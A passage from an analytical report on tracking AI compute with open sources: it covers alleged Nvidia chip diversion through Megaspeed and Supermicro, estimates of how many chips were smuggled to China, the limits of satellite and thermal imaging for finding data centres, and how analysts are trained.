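The counts may not match perfectly. Cryptopolitan reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them at the data centers. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, at least 68,000 Blackwells arrived and more than 60,000 were missing from the sites, which is more than the whole gap. The numbers fit better if the phrase refers to the value of the imports, since Blackwells cost more.

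Electricity provides a rough check. Bridge Data Centres, which hosted Megaspeed's largest site by far, had set aside 68.4 MW for the company. If that was IT power, and each chip was an H100 drawing 700 watts, the site had room for about 56,000 chips, using Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74. Running all 136,000 would take about 166 MW, and more if many were Blackwells, so Megaspeed would have needed another 100 MW or so at its smaller sites to have every chip in use. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), Bridge had given all 68.4 MW to another customer by February 2026, and it was unclear where Megaspeed's servers had gone.

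Nvidia has consistently said that it found no evidence of diversion. In November 2025 it said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", and in December that it had identified "substantially" all of them. But it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The New York Times had noticed in trade data that shipments of advanced chips stopped by late July 2025, and Nvidia had confirmed the lack of new orders without giving a reason. The listing helps explain why the shipments stopped, but the batch that Bloomberg found in November is harder to explain.

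The joint statement of November 16, 2026 confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. A week later the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will deny licence applications. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not state that diversion had occurred.

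Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the U.S. and Singaporean investigations were still open when *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported on the listing. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Malaysia is investigating whether Speedmatrix's imports left the country, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs. A credible audit that includes serial numbers could settle much of what the customs records leave uncertain.

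Chinese users could still access chips that never left Southeast Asia. Megaspeed rented capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese company Alibaba. U.S. rules generally allowed this at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened those rules in November by restricting chip exports to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

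### The Supermicro case

The largest U.S. indictment over chip diversion, brought in March 2026, charges three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of U.S. AI technology to China. The defendants are the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The company itself is not charged.

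The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of servers that went to an intermediary. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the intermediary's orders reached China, but they give no total for those servers.

On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The case against Chang was also still unproven when Sun entered his plea. Sun's plea is much stronger evidence of the scheme than an indictment, but it doesn't establish the others' guilt or how many chips reached China.

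The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was inspecting servers supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China. If so, even a warehouse visit can lead to the wrong conclusion, which is relevant to Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed.

Other cases are at earlier stages. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The U.S. departments' joint statement reports that 17 people have been charged, though not necessarily convicted, in six investigations under the Trump administration.

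### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI compute in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It combines evidence of how chips are diverted from the legitimate supply chain with evidence of resale inside China.

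The analysts compiled public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 282,000 H100e. Two unresolved cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. The analysts discount both, assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

In a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation, the midpoints for these cases are about 106,000 H100e from Supermicro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from everyone else, or 191,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. It then divides by the detection rate, the fraction of all diverted chips that investigators find, to get a national total.

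| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate reproduces nearly all of that range. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip diversion is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

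The page's main text gives a range of 10–80% for the rate, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference hardly affects the central estimate, but it raises the low end of the simplified calculation from 190,000 to 250,000.

A low detection rate also magnifies errors in individual cases, because at 25% each chip on the list counts as four in the total. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the simplified estimate falls from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000. If all of them did, it rises to about 790,000. The planned audit could therefore change the national estimate by up to about 180,000 H100e in either direction.

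Epoch AI's resale estimate starts from journalists' reports about sellers in China. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. The full resale model for both years has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

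Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. This makes the final interval narrower than either model's own, which is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent. But some of their evidence overlaps. Five smaller cases appear on both lists. The Financial Times also reported more than $1 billion of black-market sales between April and July 2025, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers sold came from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

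Two earlier estimates of chip smuggling look similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the medians.

| | CNAS, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
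| Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 169,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e | 103,000 | 312,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Most of the disagreement between the estimates is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI's cumulative chip count is about 23% higher than the other two estimates combined, but its total in H100-equivalents (H100e) is 47% higher because it assumes a newer mix of chips.

The agreement is weak confirmation because the three estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its per-vendor volumes from CNAS. If journalists overestimated the number of active sellers, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's estimate from diversion cases is the most independent part of the comparison, though it depends heavily on the guessed detection rate.

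The U.S. officials' mid-2025 figure of about 25,000 chips is far lower than any of these medians. It is also hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report, since Epoch AI converts the reported sales into about 24,000 chips in roughly three months. The officials may have counted only chips they could confirm.

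## What open sources miss, and how analysts are trained

People who count data centers, like investigators of chip smuggling, have to guess how many they missed. Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but that applies only to sites already on its list. Those sites held an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute in December 2026. Most of the rest is probably at sites that nobody has tried to hide. Epoch AI says that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news stories or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

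The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Analysts have found other targets this way, including a field of missile silos near Hami, China, which a nuclear analyst discovered in July 2021, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. But silos form a regular pattern in open desert, while a data center can stand among warehouses of the same shape in a business park.

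### Searching for unknown sites

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could recognise data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that his classifier recognised every sampled site above 10 MW but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish a failure rate. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centers would still miss all four one time in 16. The result also doesn't show that the limit is 10 MW, because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites Clymer used. That number matters just as much, because at 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%, while a hundred out of a hundred would limit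 it to about 3%.

They also give no false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly flags. That rate largely determines whether a national search is practical. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 5 million commercial and industrial buildings, 100 of which are AI data centers. A classifier that recognises all 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would produce about 5,000 false alarms, so only one in 51 flagged buildings would be a data center. Checking them all with sharp images at $300 each would cost about $1.5 million.

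A second test that wrongly passed 1% of the false alarms would reduce them to about 50, but only if it failed on different buildings from the first. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, which they describe as independent, but their own examples cast doubt on this. They list hospitals, hotels and supermarkets as having both cooling equipment and steady power use similar to those of a 1,000 H100e site, so a supermarket mistaken for such a site in images may well be mistaken for one in electricity records too.

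### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detection weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100e, which they equate with 10 MW. They base this on how cooling equipment differs at smaller sites.

A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computing equipment fits in about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. But 3% is still 30,000 of every million smaller buildings, so an analyst would also have to recognise the particular size and arrangement of the towers.

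A site with 1,000 H100e usually uses an air-cooled chiller like those on mid-size offices. An installation of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use around 0.1 MW.

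Heat reveals a site, so the detection limit is better stated in megawatts than in H100e. An IT power supply of 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100e with the hardware in Stargate Abilene's first building, and about 14,000 with the TPUs that Epoch AI assumes for the third Omaha building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites a 1.6-fold annual improvement in chip performance per watt. At that rate, the same 10 MW site would hold about 2.5 times as much compute after two years.

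They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold each year. Together, the two rates would shrink a 10 MW training run to about 2 MW after one year, within the range that Clymer's classifier missed. This reduction matters most for an agreement that tries to keep all models below a fixed level of ability. But developers competing to build the most capable model still have a reason to use the largest sites.

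A developer might also spread one training run over several sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each replace one site with 100,000. Each smaller site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 U.S. homes. Scher and Thiergart expect such runs to become practical for some developers, though at a higher cost. But more sites would give investigators more chances to find one. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, investigators would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With a 1% chance per site, that would fall to 18%.

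Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement should track chips, starting at the factory. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make them, and these plants are far easier to monitor than every building with a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if this worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification, including devices attached to chips, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

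All these limits are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Researchers using open sources have barely measured how much uncertainty concealment adds. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

### Do unowned chips limit hidden capacity?

Koopmanschap and Barten also try to estimate an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster by counting chips without a known owner. Epoch AI's ownership data assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million and smaller or unknown owners hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, which would then be the upper limit for any hidden cluster.

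This calculation subtracts one large estimate from another, so a small error in either can greatly change the result. If the world total were 5% too low, the unexplained remainder would double. Epoch AI's Nvidia count, measured in H100e, was about 7% below Nvidia's own disclosure. The 20.2 million figure also closely matches Epoch AI's total in H100e, so Koopmanschap and Barten appear to have treated a measure of performance as a number of physical chips.

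A more basic problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI assigns chips to Microsoft or Google by dividing up sales revenue, without tracing them to buildings. A named company could run an undisclosed site with chips correctly attributed to it, so hidden capacity could exceed the million chips with no named owner.

Smuggled chips are another difficulty. Nvidia recorded their original sale, so the total probably includes them, most likely under smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, which would account for much of the million. The top of its range, 1.6 million, would exceed it.

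Electricity sets a tighter limit on a single site. At Abilene's ratio of power to compute, a million H100e would need about 810 MW of IT power, nearly as much as all eight buildings there combined. Koopmanschap and Barten consider even a site one-tenth that size difficult to conceal. Their subtraction is more useful for showing how much compute lacks a known owner than for predicting what one hidden site could contain.

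### What images leave out at a known site

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption from images. The Federation replies in its study that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

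The reply concedes that images can't show the chips, and Epoch AI's record supports Heim and Pilz here. Its estimates for the first and third buildings in Omaha differ almost threefold, even though the buildings have equal power, because of an assumption about which TPUs are inside. Heim and Pilz's doubt about power is justified for consumption, since a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. But they seem too pessimistic about capacity, which analysts have estimated well enough to be useful.

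When the Federation studied Colossus 1, the local utility had labelled one planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This agrees with the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site, but the announcement came months before the study, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. The study puts Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site at roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. An analyst could use that range to distinguish Colossus from a 20 MW site, but not to determine whether xAI has added 50 MW.

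Images taken during construction may reveal more, because the foundation layout is visible before the roof goes on and can indicate how many rows of server racks will fit. The study suggests using this to estimate capacity but doesn't work through an example.

Thermal images could help analysts tell whether the equipment is running. Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, while thermal sensors record heat from roofs, chillers and substations. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, on March 30, 2026. At that resolution, one of Omaha's 5.5-metre fans is less than two pixels wide, so an analyst could probably see that a bank of cooling towers was warm but not count its fans.

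SatVu (2025) advertised the technique with a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, took the company's Rockdale picture before its camera failed. The site mines bitcoin, and mining machines, like AI chips, turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The picture therefore shows that thermal imaging can detect a large electrical load, but not that it can identify AI.

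### From capacity to a training run

Knowing a data center's exact capacity wouldn't tell analysts who uses it, and Epoch AI says the rental arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's own Omaha site, but labels this "speculative".

To estimate what a developer did with the chips, analysts also need to know how long a training run lasted and what fraction of the chips' peak performance it achieved, but outsiders rarely know either.

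Training compute = H100e × 1.979 quadrillion operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Abilene's first building, at 127,000 H100e, could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days and nearly 8 × 10^26 in 90 days, assuming 40% utilisation. An analyst who knew the building's capacity exactly, but wrongly assumed that one model had occupied it for 90 days when it had trained for only 12, could overestimate that model's training compute almost eightfold. Developers also use their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train models they never release, so the size of a data center is weak evidence of how much compute went into any one model.

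### When publication closes a source

Analysts can lose access to evidence by publishing it. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems in its GPU Clusters dataset and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It says it does this to protect its public sources and reduce the risk that owners will remove information. It adopted this practice after reports that Chinese institutions had become less open because American think tanks were drawing attention to them.

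This makes the data harder to check. A Chinese cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have from 9,500 to just under 15,000. The dataset's documentation shows a source for only 286 of 482 records, and anonymised Chinese entries probably make up most of the other 196. Without a name or source, a reader can't tell whether two entries describe the same cluster or whether a planned system was ever built. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request, which allows some checking, but Epoch chooses who does it.

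Losing a source can also distort a trend. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in Chinese procurement documents covering about six months. If a later search found ten, institutions might have bought fewer chips, or they might have stopped naming them in public notices. Before treating the drop as evidence that export controls had worked, an analyst would need to track how many notices of all kinds the same institutions were publishing.

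### Skills and training

Analysts need several skills to guard against these failures. Training in image reading would help them avoid mistakes like the misidentified cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site, and some power engineering would help them notice that the resulting 1.5 GW estimate was unrealistic for one building. Chinese tenders and award notices require someone who reads Chinese well enough to tell a plan from a purchase. Analysts also need probability to judge false alarms and make an honest guess about the cases nobody found.

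Much of the remaining work is records research. The Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen pieces together budget documents, treaty data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. The dispute over xAI's turbines likewise depended on permit records and regulations. Analysts also have to decide what to leave out of a publication to keep a source available.

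A trained imagery analyst with years of professional experience wrote the Federation of American Scientists' data-center study. The analyst entered this field through two programs. In the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs participants with mentors on research projects, the analyst contributed satellite analysis to Epoch AI's data-center database. A fall 2025 fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, then funded the study. The analyst warns that interpreting images can be a barrier for newcomers. The programs provided a subject, colleagues and money to someone who could already read images, so this career is weak evidence that they can teach a beginner to do so.

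Other organisations teach parts of the work. RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have run AI policy research fellowships. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, has taught general open-source methods through workshops and guides. Fellowship topics and entry requirements can change between rounds. SPAR is useful for this work only when a mentor offers a suitable project.

Analysts can start training with free material. The Federation's *A Guide to Satellite Imagery in the Nuclear Age* (December 2025) explains the basics using a Chinese reactor as an example. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*, a webinar and training session held on February 24, 2026, introduced open-source tools for acquiring, exporting and processing satellite images. Its transcript is online.

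### A practice task

Google's Omaha site is a good first exercise because a permit gives the cooling flow and Epoch AI has published an estimate to compare against. The exercise works best if the reader writes down an answer before looking at that estimate.

1. Find the campus in Google Earth and count the finished buildings. Use free Sentinel-2 images to date the land clearing and each roof.
2. Count the cooling towers and fans beside one building, and measure a fan's diameter.
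3. Convert the water flow in the permit into cooling capacity, using the industry convention described earlier.
4. Estimate IT power per building, then multiply by the number of buildings that appear to be running. Give a 90% interval as well as a central value.
5. Choose a likely chip for each building from its opening date, and convert the power into H100e.

Dividing the resulting 211.7 MW by an assumed overhead of 1.1 gives about 190 MW per building, or 580 MW for three. Epoch AI lists 237 MW and 199,000 H100e for the site, based on images up to May 2026. The 580 MW estimate is 2.4 times Epoch AI's power figure, mainly because the towers have spare capacity. Generator ratings from an air-quality permit would provide a useful second estimate.

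Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate, so matching it shows only that the reader can reproduce the method. A harder version of the task is to choose a building still under construction, record its expected capacity and opening date, and wait for the operator to announce them. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites to choose from.
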